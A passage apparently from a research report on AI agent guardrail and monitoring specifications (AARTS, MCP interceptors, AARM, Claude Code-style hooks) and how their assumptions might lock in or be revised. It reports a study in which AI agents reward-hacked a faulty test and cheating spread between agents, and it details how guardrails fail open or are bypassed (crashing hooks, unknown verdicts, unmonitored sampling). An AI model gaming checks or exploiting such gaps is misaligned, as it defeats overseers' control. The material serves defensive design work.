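- 572 lacked authority. Of these, 338 were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, and 268 involved something that belonged to someone else.

A call could fall into both groups, and 164 of the 411 broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own. Still, a guardrail given only the tool's name and arguments could not reliably have recognised most of these calls.

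The journal also prevents some repeated actions. LeanGuard records an approved call before the tool runs, so if a refund request times out, the agent can't simply try again and pay the customer twice. A guardrail that keeps no record of the calls it has checked would need the host to report the unfinished refund.

In a second test, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the researchers had only let the agents read data. The telecoms results are more informative because those tasks rarely required changing data. Attack success there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

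LeanGuard's rules have a formal proof behind them, but the guarantee holds only if the software reports the database accurately and every important call goes through the check. Microsoft's specification and AARTS leave both conditions to the host.

### Missing labels and missing actions

Even a complete history may not show which information is private. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a calendar. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague the reason. There is no attacker, and the agent is allowed to read the calendar, move meetings and send email.

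MCP lets a tool's developer describe what the tool does, but these descriptions are optional and clients are advised not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A guardrail could then stop private calendar details from reaching the email tool. In a formal model of this design, software searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length and found leaks without the rules but none with them, while harmless rescheduling remained possible. The model assumes the labels are correct, but a company that connects its agent to a stranger's tool would still need a reason to believe them.

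Doshi and colleagues also propose rules that require an action, such as notifying everyone invited when the agent moves a meeting. Such rules are awkward to enforce through an interface built around proposed actions, because when the agent omits a required action, there is no tool call to check.

Agents often omit actions they should take. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 office, finance and customer-service scenarios. Missing calls were the largest category of failure for the stronger models, at about 57% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 46–48% for Claude Opus 4.5. For example, an agent might create a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Models also did worse on longer tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5's average score falling from 82.3 on one-step tasks to 51.2 on seven-step tasks.

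The researchers then added guardrails that received the whole conversation, the available tools and the proposed calls. With this information, a guardrail can detect that the agent has skipped the conflict check when it tries to create the event. The guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and caused only 2 of the 429 that had already succeeded to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the results, so the same weaknesses could have affected all three steps. The study didn't compare these guardrails with versions that received less context, so it shows that a check with this context can help, but not how much of the benefit came from the extra information. An AARTS host at the Basic level doesn't have to send the engine any of the conversation.

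### Passing the tests without catching anything

An engine that answers "allow" to every event can follow the AARTS message format, and the host that consults it can still earn the Comprehensive level. Similarly, if a policy mistakenly permits outside email, Microsoft's test still passes because both versions of the software permit it.

The names of product settings can be misleading too. AARTS suggests presets called "strict", "balanced" and "permissive" for how confident an engine must be before it denies an action. Vendors choose the threshold for each preset, so one company's "balanced" setting may allow an action that another's blocks.

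A poor check can also encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct solution would always fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the test, and agents could stop and report the fault. An automatic check marked code "accepted" whenever it passed the visible tests, and in many of the experiments agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

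When the record contained a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The check had worked as specified, but the agents treated its approval as permission. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them in the record also cheated.

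Cheating also spread when nobody had labelled it "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. A guardrail that judges each agent separately can't detect this spread. AARTS lets an engine inspect what an agent reads from a shared file, but it doesn't require the host to remove rejected work from that file.

These results come from one kind of programming task, and most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a conformance test that runs one agent at a time could miss the problem, because only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone.

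The specifications also leave open how much to tell an agent about a check. AARTS requires the host to tell the user why an action was denied, but it doesn't require the host to tell the agent. Sankar and colleagues found that when LeanGuard named the broken rule and gave a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents properly completed 48 of the actions it had first denied, up from 34. Vaid found a risk in explaining a weak check. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not told this. An explanation can therefore help an agent follow a sound rule or show it how to satisfy a bad one, and the host's developer has to judge which is more likely.

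### Who is acting, and who approved it?

OpenAI advises companies deploying agents to distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent, the software running it and the task. The standard fields in an AARTS event identify the host and session but not the person, so an engine that relies on them can't let a sales director disclose the £40,000 limit but stop a trainee from doing so. Microsoft's snapshot can include a user's role if the host supplies it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, a separate component handles identity and trust between agents, so a company that adopts only the policy format has to find its own way to handle them.

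It also matters who does the checking. In AARTS, the engine reports its own name when it connects. The MCP draft that WorkOS describes reserves a field for a signature, which could eventually prove that a validator had checked a message. Until the group defines the signature, a server that receives a message marked as checked has to trust the sender. Some developers have already built their own signed receipts, but one company's software may be unable to verify another's receipts.

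The IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an early draft about proving that a control instruction reached an agent, states such limits more openly. It says it does not cover how to authenticate an agent, whether an instruction is correct, or whether every action passed through the control. The gaps are large, but a buyer can see them and look for other products to fill them.

### Privacy of the inspected data

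A guardrail that receives more context can make better decisions, but it also collects more private information. At the Standard level, an AARTS engine receives the full prompt, which could include the whole negotiating file. If the engine is a vendor's remote service, a company might send its secrets to the vendor just to check whether its agent is about to leak them.

AARTS forbids engines from sending prompts or tool data to external services without the user's explicit consent, and it keeps logs local by default. It doesn't set a retention period or limit which of the vendor's staff may read the data. The user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the prompt, such as the sender of an email. The contract between the vendor and its customer will probably settle these questions.

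AARTS's rules on passwords are inconsistent. It recommends that hosts mask a detected password when they list it as a security-relevant item, but it also requires them to pass such items on unchanged. The event must still contain the tool's complete input, so a password typed into a command reaches the engine even if the host masks it in the list.

Agent Governance Toolkit leaves prompts, tool arguments and personal data out of its telemetry by default, but an operator can still connect a classifier or language model run by another company. The operator then decides how much of the snapshot to send.

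### Patents and control of the text

AARTS postpones decisions about patents, contributor agreements, version numbering and a formal working group. It argues that full governance would be premature before there is a community to govern. But a patent holder could contribute a useful technique, wait until many hosts depend on it and then ask for royalties. It is easier to get patent holders to commit to free licensing before anyone knows which patents will be valuable.

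The MIT licence on Microsoft's specification has no explicit patent clause. It also matters who manages changes to the specification. Microsoft's launch post and later documentation describe redaction differently but share the version label "0.3.1-beta", so a developer who checks only the label can't tell which behaviour to expect.

### The case for leaving things open

Early rules can also be wrong. MCP's November 2025 release included an experimental feature for long-running tasks. Production use revealed so many problems that the maintainers redesigned it and moved it out of the core protocol, and developers who had adopted the first version had to migrate. Removing sessions, which had been part of MCP since 2024, also broke existing software. A detailed format for recording an agent's history, if written today, could easily need breaking changes too.

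Leaving something out can also prevent duplication. Degiorgio dropped the observing type of interceptor partly because the industry was already adopting OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, and a second format might have split those efforts. Detection is also a good thing to leave unspecified, since attackers change their methods faster than a committee can revise a specification.

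The arguments for waiting are strongest where nobody yet knows the right answer. Even then, a specification can require products to disclose what they do. For example, a host could declare whether its snapshot includes earlier tool calls, and a policy that needs them could refuse to run without them. The case for waiting is much weaker for the conflict over verdicts in AARTS. AARTS already contains both rules, and it could state which one applies to separate products without further research.

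## Do the three histories predict lock-in for guardrail specifications?

Correcting a draft such as AARTS takes little work while few products depend on it. OAuth, TLS and Kubernetes show how much harder correction can become, but the delays in correcting them varied widely, and only one of the cases below clearly meets the test for lock-in. Guardrail specifications share some of the conditions that slowed those corrections, though many agent products are much easier to update than a printer or a network device.

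### How long corrections took

| Assumption | First specified | Failure known | Repair available | Removed, or default changed | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth: whoever starts a request also approves it | 2007 | April 2009 | June 2009 | 2009 | Old client libraries |
| OAuth: a client deals with one known server | 2012 | 2016 | 2022 | 2012 text unchanged; MCP added the check in 2026 | Clients and servers both had to change |
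| OAuth: whoever holds a token may use it | 2012 | 2010, in draft | 2023 | Not yet | Three parties must change, and short-lived tokens are cheaper |
| TLS: authenticating before encrypting is safe | 1999 | 2002 | 2008 | 2018 | Old clients, and patches that cost less than replacement |
| TLS: networks will pass unfamiliar handshakes | 1999 | 2017 | Late 2017 | Never; TLS 1.3 imitates TLS 1.2 | Other companies' middleboxes |
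| Kubernetes: a failed webhook can let requests through | 2017 | No dated incident | 2019 | 2019, for new configurations | Old configurations kept their setting |
| Kubernetes: containers can run without a system-call filter | By 2016 | January 2022 | August 2021 | Not yet | Fear of breaking existing applications |

The time between a known failure and a standardized repair ranged from two months to thirteen years, so the table gives no typical delay to apply to guardrails. A repair also didn't always solve the problem. TLS 1.3 came nineteen years after TLS 1.0, and a safer way to encrypt was available for more than half of that time.

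Corrections went fastest when a few organisations could act for everyone else, as the large OAuth services did in 2009. The Kubernetes project reversed its webhook default 21 months after the first beta. But having one organisation in charge doesn't guarantee a correction, since the same project still leaves system calls unfiltered by default. The webhook change didn't affect existing configurations, whereas a default filter could have broken running applications.

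### Which cases pass the test

An assumption is locked in if it fails in real deployments, a better and practical alternative exists, and adopters keep it because they would have to switch together. The middlebox case meets all three conditions, because browser developers had a working TLS 1.3 but couldn't turn it on alone. But the delay lasted only about a year, and middleboxes locked in the appearance of the handshake rather than a belief about attackers.

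The retirement of TLS 1.0 comes close, because the browser companies needed a shared date. The unsafe encryption order doesn't meet the third part, because updated browsers and servers didn't have to wait for any others.

The case of bearer tokens remains undecided because evidence is lacking that companies are waiting for their partners before requiring DPoP. The other two OAuth assumptions fail the third part because engineers replaced one within months and a client can guard against the other without help from servers. Both Kubernetes defaults also fail it because any administrator acting alone can change them.

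On this evidence, a guardrail specification is more likely to acquire a weak default that most users never change than an assumption that nobody can avoid. True lock-in is most likely where third-party products read the format and neither the host's developer nor the guardrail's developer can update them.

### The hooks that other products copied

The clearest signs of an installed base come from Claude Code's hooks, a format that no standards group wrote. According to Cursor's *Third Party Hooks*, Cursor by default loads hooks written for Claude Code and translates the event and tool names, so "PreToolUse" becomes "preToolUse" and "Bash" becomes "Shell". IBM added hooks to its coding agent Bob in August 2026, and all five events in the first release had names that Claude Code also uses. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has its own names for most events but keeps a variable called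 CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR "for compatibility".

These products also share a convention for exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they end. Zero normally means success. In Cursor, Bob and Gemini CLI, a hook that returns 2 before a tool call blocks the call. Cursor and Gemini CLI treat any other nonzero code as a fault in the hook and let the action go ahead. A Python script normally returns 1 when it crashes, so a guardrail that crashes allows the action it was meant to check. If a script reports its denial as structured text but prints a stray line first, Gemini CLI can't read the denial and allows the action.

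The convention therefore carries the fail-open assumption about attackers from one product to the next. The shared names and the compatibility variable suggest that companies copied at least part of the hook format. Resilient Cyber describes the spread of hooks as uncoordinated, with each company discovering that instructions to the model aren't enough, and that may be true of the need for hooks.

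Security firms now build on hooks. Cursor's *Hooks* lists eight partners, including 1Password, Semgrep and Snyk. Yet Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls one of the filters that decide when a hook runs "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for rules that must always hold. As with HTTP, people have started using a convenient mechanism for more demanding purposes.

This still isn't lock-in, because a company can turn on Cursor's "failClosed" setting without asking anyone. The setting blocks the action if a hook crashes, times out or returns unreadable output. It is off by default, like the Kubernetes filter.

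Products built on unfinished drafts offer weaker evidence. MCP Hangar's developers have already implemented the proposed event model, mutators and a command that lists interceptors. They say they want to influence the specification "toward our architecture", which is how early products can shape a standard. But they also keep their internal event types separate from the public format, so a change in the draft shouldn't force them to rebuild all the code behind that format.

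### What the adoption figures measure

AARM offers the most detailed figures. On 30 April 2026, Errico counted 42 companies in its registry, only three of which (Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal) had passed a conformance review. AARM's undated *Builder Registry* has 57 entries under "Aligned", and its Cloud Security Alliance home page, also undated, shows five conformant products. Airia (2026), a vendor, put the worldwide total at fewer than ten when it announced its own conformance on 3 August.

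The larger numbers are weak evidence of adoption. A company can join the "Aligned" list by declaring that it works on the same problem, without conformance testing. The conformant products have passed a review, but their number doesn't measure how many customers use them or how many agent actions they check.

The public evidence on Microsoft's specification consists mainly of endorsements. Microsoft's page carries statements from eleven partners but no count of deployments. Aviatrix and KPMG report taking part in the private preview, while Zscaler's statement promotes Zscaler products and doesn't mention the specification. An IBM architect writes that experience with the specification helped the company build agents for clients, although IBM's own coding agent uses Claude Code's event names. Gen's figure of "over a dozen agent platforms" refers to the fragmentation that AARTS is meant to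 fix, not to platforms that use AARTS.

Download counts are no better as a measure. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks for TRACE, a related specification for producing evidence about what an agent did. Automated build systems can download the same package many times a day, so the number of users could be far lower.

In Arthur's model, a market locks in once one technology's lead passes a threshold. These figures can't show which technology leads or by how much.

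### Badges and regulators

A conformance badge can keep a security assumption in use even when the products are technically easy to replace. Errico calls AARM's Conformant status "the bar that enterprise buyers can actually procure against", and Airia compares it to SOC 2, the security report that many companies demand from software suppliers. If buyers write AARM 1.0 into their contracts, a vendor whose better design doesn't fit the standard's six requirements may be unable to bid.

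The review process could make revision easier. Errico first interviewed vendors himself, which took about half a day each. An AI agent now conducts the interview in about an hour and requires a document or screenshot for every "yes". The working group makes the final decision. If certification is quick, vendors have less reason to resist a new version that requires them to repeat it. But a screenshot can show that a control exists without showing that it stops an attack.

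The membership rules can have the opposite effect. A conformant vendor must take part in the AARM community, so the companies that would have to pass stricter tests can also influence what those tests require. Some may oppose changes that threaten their badge, while others may welcome a test that their competitors would fail.

Badges can also suggest that the list of threats is complete. AARM's home page presents its eleven classes as "all known classes of attack on agentic AI", which gives a buyer little reason to ask about a twelfth. But the list is still open, and the Cloud Security Alliance invites members to help shape the threat model on its *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page. AARM also isn't the only badge, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* that the Alliance began recognising another certification for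 agents in July.

Regulators could have a stronger effect than buyers. According to the Agent Control Standard's press release, carried by 01net, the EU AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, call for ways to intervene in a running system but don't specify how to build them. The release presents the standard as the missing technical layer. This is a bid for official adoption and doesn't show that the EU or NIST has adopted the text.

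The effect would depend on how officials wrote the rule. A requirement that a person be able to stop an agent could remain in force while formats changed. A rule that named version 1.0 of a specification would keep that version's assumptions in use until officials amended the rule, even if every vendor wanted to change them. Buyers got around the Orange Book by choosing systems with lower ratings, but a legal requirement might not allow that.

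### Why guardrails may be easier to change

No guardrail specification has become dominant. Besides the four compared earlier, the Agent Control Standard has its own hooks for events such as storing a memory or calling a sub-agent, and coding agents have their own hooks too. A company unhappy with one format can still choose another.

Many hosts also come from companies that can update them centrally. Cursor's cloud service synchronises hooks to all members of an enterprise team every thirty minutes. A security department could therefore replace a faulty guardrail on every connected laptop faster than it could update one of the printers that obstructed TLS 1.3. However, the service updates only the hooks that the company manages, and developers may have written others for individual projects.

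Small adapters already connect several formats. In *IBM Bob Lifecycle Hooks for Agentic Development*, Eisele (2026) built one set of policy checks that works with Bob, Codex and Claude Code through a short configuration file for each. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, describes hook configuration as "largely identical" across coding agents, although the responses differ. Geordie exchanges policies with Microsoft's format but keeps its own product as the main place to write them.

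Eisele's adapter also shows how converting a guardrail from documentation alone can go wrong. His scripts had to accept three variants of the event data, including two for Bob because the installed program sent a different variant from the one in IBM's documentation. The documentation also said that the check after a tool call runs when the tool has failed, but the version he inspected skipped it.

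Coding agents may make conversion even easier. An agent could translate several hundred policies into a new format, then run the old and new versions on the same recorded events and list every verdict that differs. This would reduce one of the obstacles to switching that David identified, investment that is hard to reverse. Converting the policies wouldn't provide data that a host never collected, or get a partner to support the new format. A company might also want people to review the result closely, since an agent would be rewriting rules that constrain agents.

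### Rivals that share an assumption

Competition between formats prevents lock-in to any one of them, but it can make their common weaknesses more durable. Suppose three hosts supply different information to a guardrail:

- Host A supplies the tool call, the user's request and labels for confidential data.
- Host B supplies the tool call and the user's request.
- Host C supplies the tool call and the labels.

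A vendor that wants the same policy to work on all three can rely only on what they have in common:

F_A ∩ F_B ∩ F_C = {tool call}.

Ray's result implies that the best policy restricted to this shared information has an error rate at least as high as the best policy that uses everything a given host supplies. Every host in the example gives the guardrail useful information beyond the tool call, but the portable policy ignores it. If most vendors write portable policies, host developers have little reason to add more information.

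Cursor's support for Claude Code hooks has some of these limits. Cursor doesn't run hooks attached to Claude Code's PermissionRequest event. In its own hook format, it accepts "ask" as an answer before a tool runs but doesn't currently enforce it, so a careful vendor would use only "allow" and "deny" there. Cursor also gives hooks the user's email address when it is available, but a guardrail that must work on hosts without this field can't depend on it.

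However, a shared assumption isn't necessarily locked in. Most of the specifications trust the host, but a company that doubts its hosts can add another check on the network without waiting for the rest of the industry. It can't fix missing information about the source of each piece of text in the same way, because the host may be the only one that has this information, and most hosts would have to supply it. Of the assumptions in these specifications, the assumption that a guardrail can work without knowing the source of the text seems the most likely to meet the third part of the test.

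### The standards that disappeared

OAuth, TLS and Kubernetes are unusual because they succeeded. Many early specifications attract few users and disappear along with their mistakes, often leaving little record. Estimates of the chance that a given draft will cause lasting trouble will therefore be too high if they are based only on successful standards.

Suppose developers publish 100 specifications, five become widely used, and two of those five keep a harmful assumption for decades. Someone who studies only the five successful ones finds lasting harm in 40% of cases, but the rate across all 100 is 2%. The 2% rate estimates how likely a new draft is to cause such harm, while the 40% rate is more useful to someone reviewing a draft that already has many users.

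Filling the table with assumptions that caused trouble adds another bias. TLS has assumed a hostile network since the 1990s, and that assumption has served it well. Counting every long-lived assumption would make persistence look less harmful.

Lock-in could also look rarer than it is because these standards attracted researchers who found their flaws and maintainers who could repair them. A moderately successful standard might have users who depend on it but nobody looking for problems. The cases also influenced one another, since OAuth relies on TLS and MCP borrowed from OAuth and Kubernetes, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated histories would.

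In a fairer study, researchers would start now by listing the assumptions in every guardrail draft from 2025 and 2026, including drafts with few users. In five years, they would check which drafts survived and which assumptions changed. They would need to decide in advance how slow a change must be to count as lock-in, because almost any delay can look like lock-in afterwards.

The thesis would be much weaker if a widely used format required a new security field and most independent hosts supplied it within, say, two years, without a law or a dominant company forcing them. It would also be weaker if companies routinely moved to a better format one at a time and lost little by going first. MCP's quick reversals are some evidence against the thesis, but MCP has a central group of maintainers. A better test would be a change that competing hosts and guardrail vendors all have to make.

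One sign of lock-in would be host developers building support for data labels but leaving it switched off because no guardrail reads them, while guardrail vendors say they don't read labels because no host sends them. A default that nobody bothers to change wouldn't be enough to show lock-in.

### A standard now or later

Errico argues for a common standard now, citing as precedents SIEM, a category of security-monitoring software that the research firm Gartner named in 2005, and OAuth, which grew through open working groups. OAuth is a mixed precedent because those groups are still correcting assumptions from 2012.

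Microsoft (2026) calls its specification "the MCP or A2A of agent safety" (A2A is a protocol for communication between agents). Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who co-created the Agent Control Standard, similarly argues that the industry has standardised communication but not control. Bloomberg's more specific reason, according to the Agentic AI Foundation summary, is that its customers move real money in highly regulated markets.

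Chris Hughes, who founded Resilient Cyber and co-chairs AARM's working group, cites research in which agents followed policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% with an outside monitor. The research used models from around the end of 2025. The result supports checks outside the model but not a common format for them, because a company could get the same benefit from a guardrail written for a single host.

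The Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM* (2026) argues for urgency partly because frontier models are advancing in sudden steps that quickly change what agents can do. Those changes are also a reason to expect a threat list from early 2026 to become outdated.

The case for waiting comes largely from the maintainers' own decisions. Gen Digital postponed formal governance of AARTS as premature, Degiorgio removed the detailed event formats from the MCP interceptor proposal, and Anthropic still calls hooks experimental if they use a second agent. Their caution makes sense where experience may soon show a better design. But waiting doesn't keep every question open. While standards groups discuss what should happen when a check fails, developers who copy the exit-code rule are already choosing to let the action through.

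## How could a guardrail standard be revised once products depend on it?

Maintainers can publish a new version of a standard at any time, but they can't make everyone install it. Old hosts may have to work with new guardrails for years, and an incompatibility between them can let through an action that the guardrail was supposed to stop. AARTS has postponed its rules for managing such changes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted detailed ones in 2026, though they suit ordinary features better than security assumptions.

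### A verdict that old hosts don't know

Suppose AARTS reaches version 1.0 and many hosts adopt it. Version 1.1 then adds a verdict called "quarantine", which tells the host to hold an action until an administrator has reviewed it. A company updates its security engine to 1.1 but keeps a host built for 1.0. Its agent then tries to send the email that reveals the £40,000 renewal limit:

1. At startup, the host tells the engine that it implements version "1". Section 4.2 of *AARTS* compares only major versions, so the engine answers that the two are compatible.
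2. The host reports the email to the engine. The event includes the host's full version, "1.0", which section 6.1 makes mandatory.
3. The engine finds the email suspicious and returns "quarantine".
4. The host knows only the three verdicts in section 6.5: allow, deny and ask. It treats the answer as an invalid response.
5. Under section 9.1, a host allows the action after an invalid response unless someone has configured it to fail closed. The host logs a failure and sends the email.

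Step 4 is an inference. AARTS doesn't define an invalid response, but it's hard to classify an answer outside the permitted values as anything else. A careful developer could make the host block the email anyway, but in the default mode doing so would break the specification, because section 9.1 allows a block only after an explicit "deny" or a failure in fail-closed mode.

Before the upgrade, the engine would have returned "deny" or "ask", and the host would have stopped the email or checked with the user. Updating the guardrail therefore made the company less safe. The AARTS design goals include a guarantee that new interception points won't break existing products, but no such guarantee for verdicts.

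The best fix is to require engines to return only verdicts that exist in the version named in the event. The engine already receives "1.0" with every event, so it could answer "deny" instead of a verdict that 1.0 lacks. This would protect even hosts that nobody updates.

AARTS could also require hosts to treat any unknown verdict as "deny", as it already does with "ask" when a host has no way to ask. But that would protect only hosts built after the rule was added, so the maintainers would have to add it before version 1.0 spread. Alternatively, they could keep the verdict as "deny" and put the quarantine instruction in the optional "directives" field. Old hosts would then block the email and new ones would quarantine it, provided that hosts ignore directives they don't recognise, which AARTS doesn't currently specify.

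MCP made a similar change in July 2026, when it added a mandatory type to every result. If an older server sends a result without a type, clients must treat it as complete, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. This rule covers old messages reaching new software, whereas in the quarantine example a new message reaches old software, which can follow only the rules its developers knew about.

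### Twelve months' notice

Developers change MCP through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-2596, which the Model Context Protocol project adopted in 2026, set up a procedure for retiring features. The rules now in force appear in Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, which puts every feature in one of three states:

| State | Position of the feature | What developers should do |
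|---|---|---|
| Active | Part of the current specification | Implement it as the text requires |
| Deprecated | Still in the specification, but due for removal | Keep it out of new products and move existing ones away from it |
| Removed | Absent from the next version, though older versions still document it | Stop depending on it when they adopt that version |

Deprecating a feature requires a new SEP that gives a reason, a migration path and a notice period of at least twelve months. The reason can be that something else has replaced the feature, that it carries a security, privacy or interoperability risk nobody can mitigate in place, or that hardly anyone uses it. The policy in force also lets the core maintainers accept any other reason they consider appropriate. If the proposal names a replacement, that replacement must be Active by the time the deprecation takes effect.

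The notice period starts when a release first marks the feature as deprecated. The feature isn't removed automatically when that period ends, and the maintainers can leave it deprecated for much longer or restore it through another SEP.

Maintainers discussed how much notice to give at a meeting in New York in March 2026. Large companies there called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt", while others hesitated to promise long periods in such a fast-moving field. Twelve months covers two six-month release cycles, one for software library developers to support the replacement and one for everyone else to adopt it.

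In practice, the notice will often be longer than twelve months. In November, the Model Context Protocol maintainers announced that they would generally publish new versions on the last Tuesday of March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. If they deprecate a feature that day, its twelve months end on 30 March 2028, two days after that month's scheduled release. They then couldn't remove the feature until the September 2028 release, almost eighteen months after deprecating it.

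Some developers may still miss the warning. The best-supported official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries most developers use to build on MCP, must mark deprecated features and should issue a warning when a program uses them. But MCP messages have no field for these warnings, so a developer who writes an implementation from scratch has to read the change lists. And if an SDK supports only the latest version, a developer who rarely updates it could go straight from a release before the deprecation to one after the removal. SEP-2596 doesn't solve either problem.

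### The exception for urgent risks

The core maintainers can shorten the notice to as little as ninety days for an active security risk. The risk must be a vulnerability with a published security advisory or documented attacks, and there must be no way to mitigate it while keeping the feature.

OAuth's 2009 flaw would probably have qualified, because it had a public advisory and large services saw no better defence than switching OAuth off. The unsafe order of encryption in TLS probably wouldn't have qualified in 2002, since engineers could keep the order and try to hide which check had failed.

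A threat model that proves too narrow is even less likely to qualify for a faster timetable. Suppose experience shows that guardrails can't judge outgoing emails without knowing where the text came from. Attackers might exploit this every week, but each security advisory would probably be about a particular agent or email tool rather than the guardrail format. Vendors who opposed a faster timetable could also point to mitigations, such as a second check on the network, even if few companies used them.

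The maintainers would also have nothing to remove, because the fault is a field that the format never had. MCP's policy sets deadlines for removing features but not for adding missing ones. The maintainers could deprecate a related feature at the normal pace, but that wouldn't supply the missing information.

The release schedule limits the exception further, because a feature becomes Deprecated only when a new version comes out and Removed only in a later version. The two regular releases in 2027 are 182 days apart, so removing a feature after 90 days would require an extra release between them. Even then, SDKs may keep a removed feature for users of older versions.

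### Which rules apply to interceptors?

None of these notice periods protects a company that builds on MCP interceptors today. The policy covers only the core specification. Interceptors are an extension, and a separate proposal, SEP-3392, governs those. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes the stages an extension can pass through:

| Stage | How an extension gets there | What may change |
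|---|---|---|
| Experimental | A working group or interest group takes it on | Anything, at any time |
| Beta | The core maintainers accept a SEP, and an official SDK has a working version | Breaking changes are allowed, but should be rare, grouped together and announced first |
| Stable | A further SEP, two independent implementations that work together, and a conformance test | Published text never changes, and revisions take effect only with a new core version |
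| Part of the core | A SEP for the core specification | The twelve-month policy applies |

Interceptors have Experimental status. The maintainers advise developers to pin their products to one exact revision of an experimental specification, because revisions may be incompatible with each other. This is inconvenient for early adopters, but the group can still change any of the six design choices without a notice period.

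The extension rules could leave a guardrail switched off. Every extension is off until a developer turns it on. If an Experimental or Beta extension makes a breaking change, it should carry a new revision label, and software that doesn't recognise the label should leave the extension off. The user only loses a chart if the extension displays charts, but if it is an interceptor, the connection could continue without the check, as in the quarantine example. The rules let either side reject a request when it considers an extension mandatory, so a company that relies on interceptors for security should use that option.

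An extension's identifier is no longer enough to tell whether two versions are compatible. Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, described an earlier rule under which a breaking change gave an extension a new identifier, such as "memory-v2" in place of "memory". Now an extension normally keeps its identifier, so software also has to compare the revision label or the protocol version.

### What MCP has removed so far

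MCP's maintainers wrote the policy after making several changes without a common procedure. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists batching, which let a program send several requests in one message, as new on 26 March 2025. The project removed it 84 days later, on 18 June, with no deprecation period. A guardrail that read one request per message would have needed changes to handle this short-lived feature. SEP-2596 notes that Kubernetes avoids this problem by giving shorter notice for less mature features, but MCP still requires twelve months' notice for every core feature, regardless of maturity.

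The Model Context Protocol maintainers removed sessions in July 2026, also without a deprecation period, in the same release that introduced the twelve-month policy. They argued that this change needed a "clean break" and don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. They had published the plan in December 2025 but froze the final text only 68 days before the release, less than the shortest notice their new policy allows.

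The protocol was already widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, though an unknown share came from automated systems. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and servers that relied on sessions, browser state or long-running work to need a broader migration. The maintainers could therefore drop an assumption that many products shared, but the developers of the most complicated products had to do most of the migration work. According to the security company Akamai, quoted in SecurityWeek (2026), the new version removes several classes of vulnerability but makes security depend more on careful implementation.

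The July release only deprecated sampling, which lets an MCP server request text from the client's model. According to the Model Context Protocol registry of deprecated features, the maintainers can remove sampling in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, which is due on 28 September under the current schedule. Yet on 26 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol charter for interceptors still listed sampling among the operations to intercept.

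Sampling still works, so a guardrail should cover it while servers use it. But MCP now advises servers to contact a model provider directly. Requests would then bypass the client, where an interceptor could have inspected them, and the interceptor would flag nothing because no requests reached it. MCP Hangar also included sampling in its plan for matching the interceptor draft, along with Roots, another feature that MCP deprecated in July. A deprecation notice could prevent some of this confusion by listing the checks that will no longer receive the traffic they were built for.

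### Seven ways to change a deployed standard

Maintainers have several other methods, and each reaches only some of the six design choices.

| Method | What it can alter | What it cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| New default in a new version | What happens on failure, and other settings with a default | Trust, missing data or missing verdicts |
| Best-practice document | How people use options that already exist | Anything the format lacks |
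| Security profile | Data, timing, failure and conformance, by making options mandatory | Trust and verdicts, unless the format already has suitable options |
| Regular use of extension points | Nothing directly, but it keeps data, timing and verdicts open to change | Trust, failure settings and conformance |
| Required conformance tests | What a product must demonstrate | The other five choices |
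| Expiry date | Which versions still count as conformant | Any of the other choices, because it supplies no replacement |
| Versioned threat model | The written statement of whom to trust | Any deployed software |

**New defaults** are easy to introduce where old and new versions can run side by side, as they did when Kubernetes made webhooks fail closed. New defaults need more care in AARTS. Suppose version 2 makes failing closed the default and a vendor's new engine supports only version 2. When a version 1 host starts, the engine reports that the two are incompatible, and section 4.2 then forbids the host from sending it any events. The host must log the problem and should tell the user, but AARTS doesn't require it to stop the agent. A safer default could therefore leave old hosts with no guardrail unless vendors support both versions for several years.

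**Best-practice documents**, such as OAuth's RFC 9700, avoid this problem because they don't change the format. A similar document for AARTS could advise companies to fail closed when an agent handles payments, and to let any one of several engines block an action. Maintainers can publish such advice quickly, but it helps only those who follow it, and guardrails still can't use information that hosts don't send.

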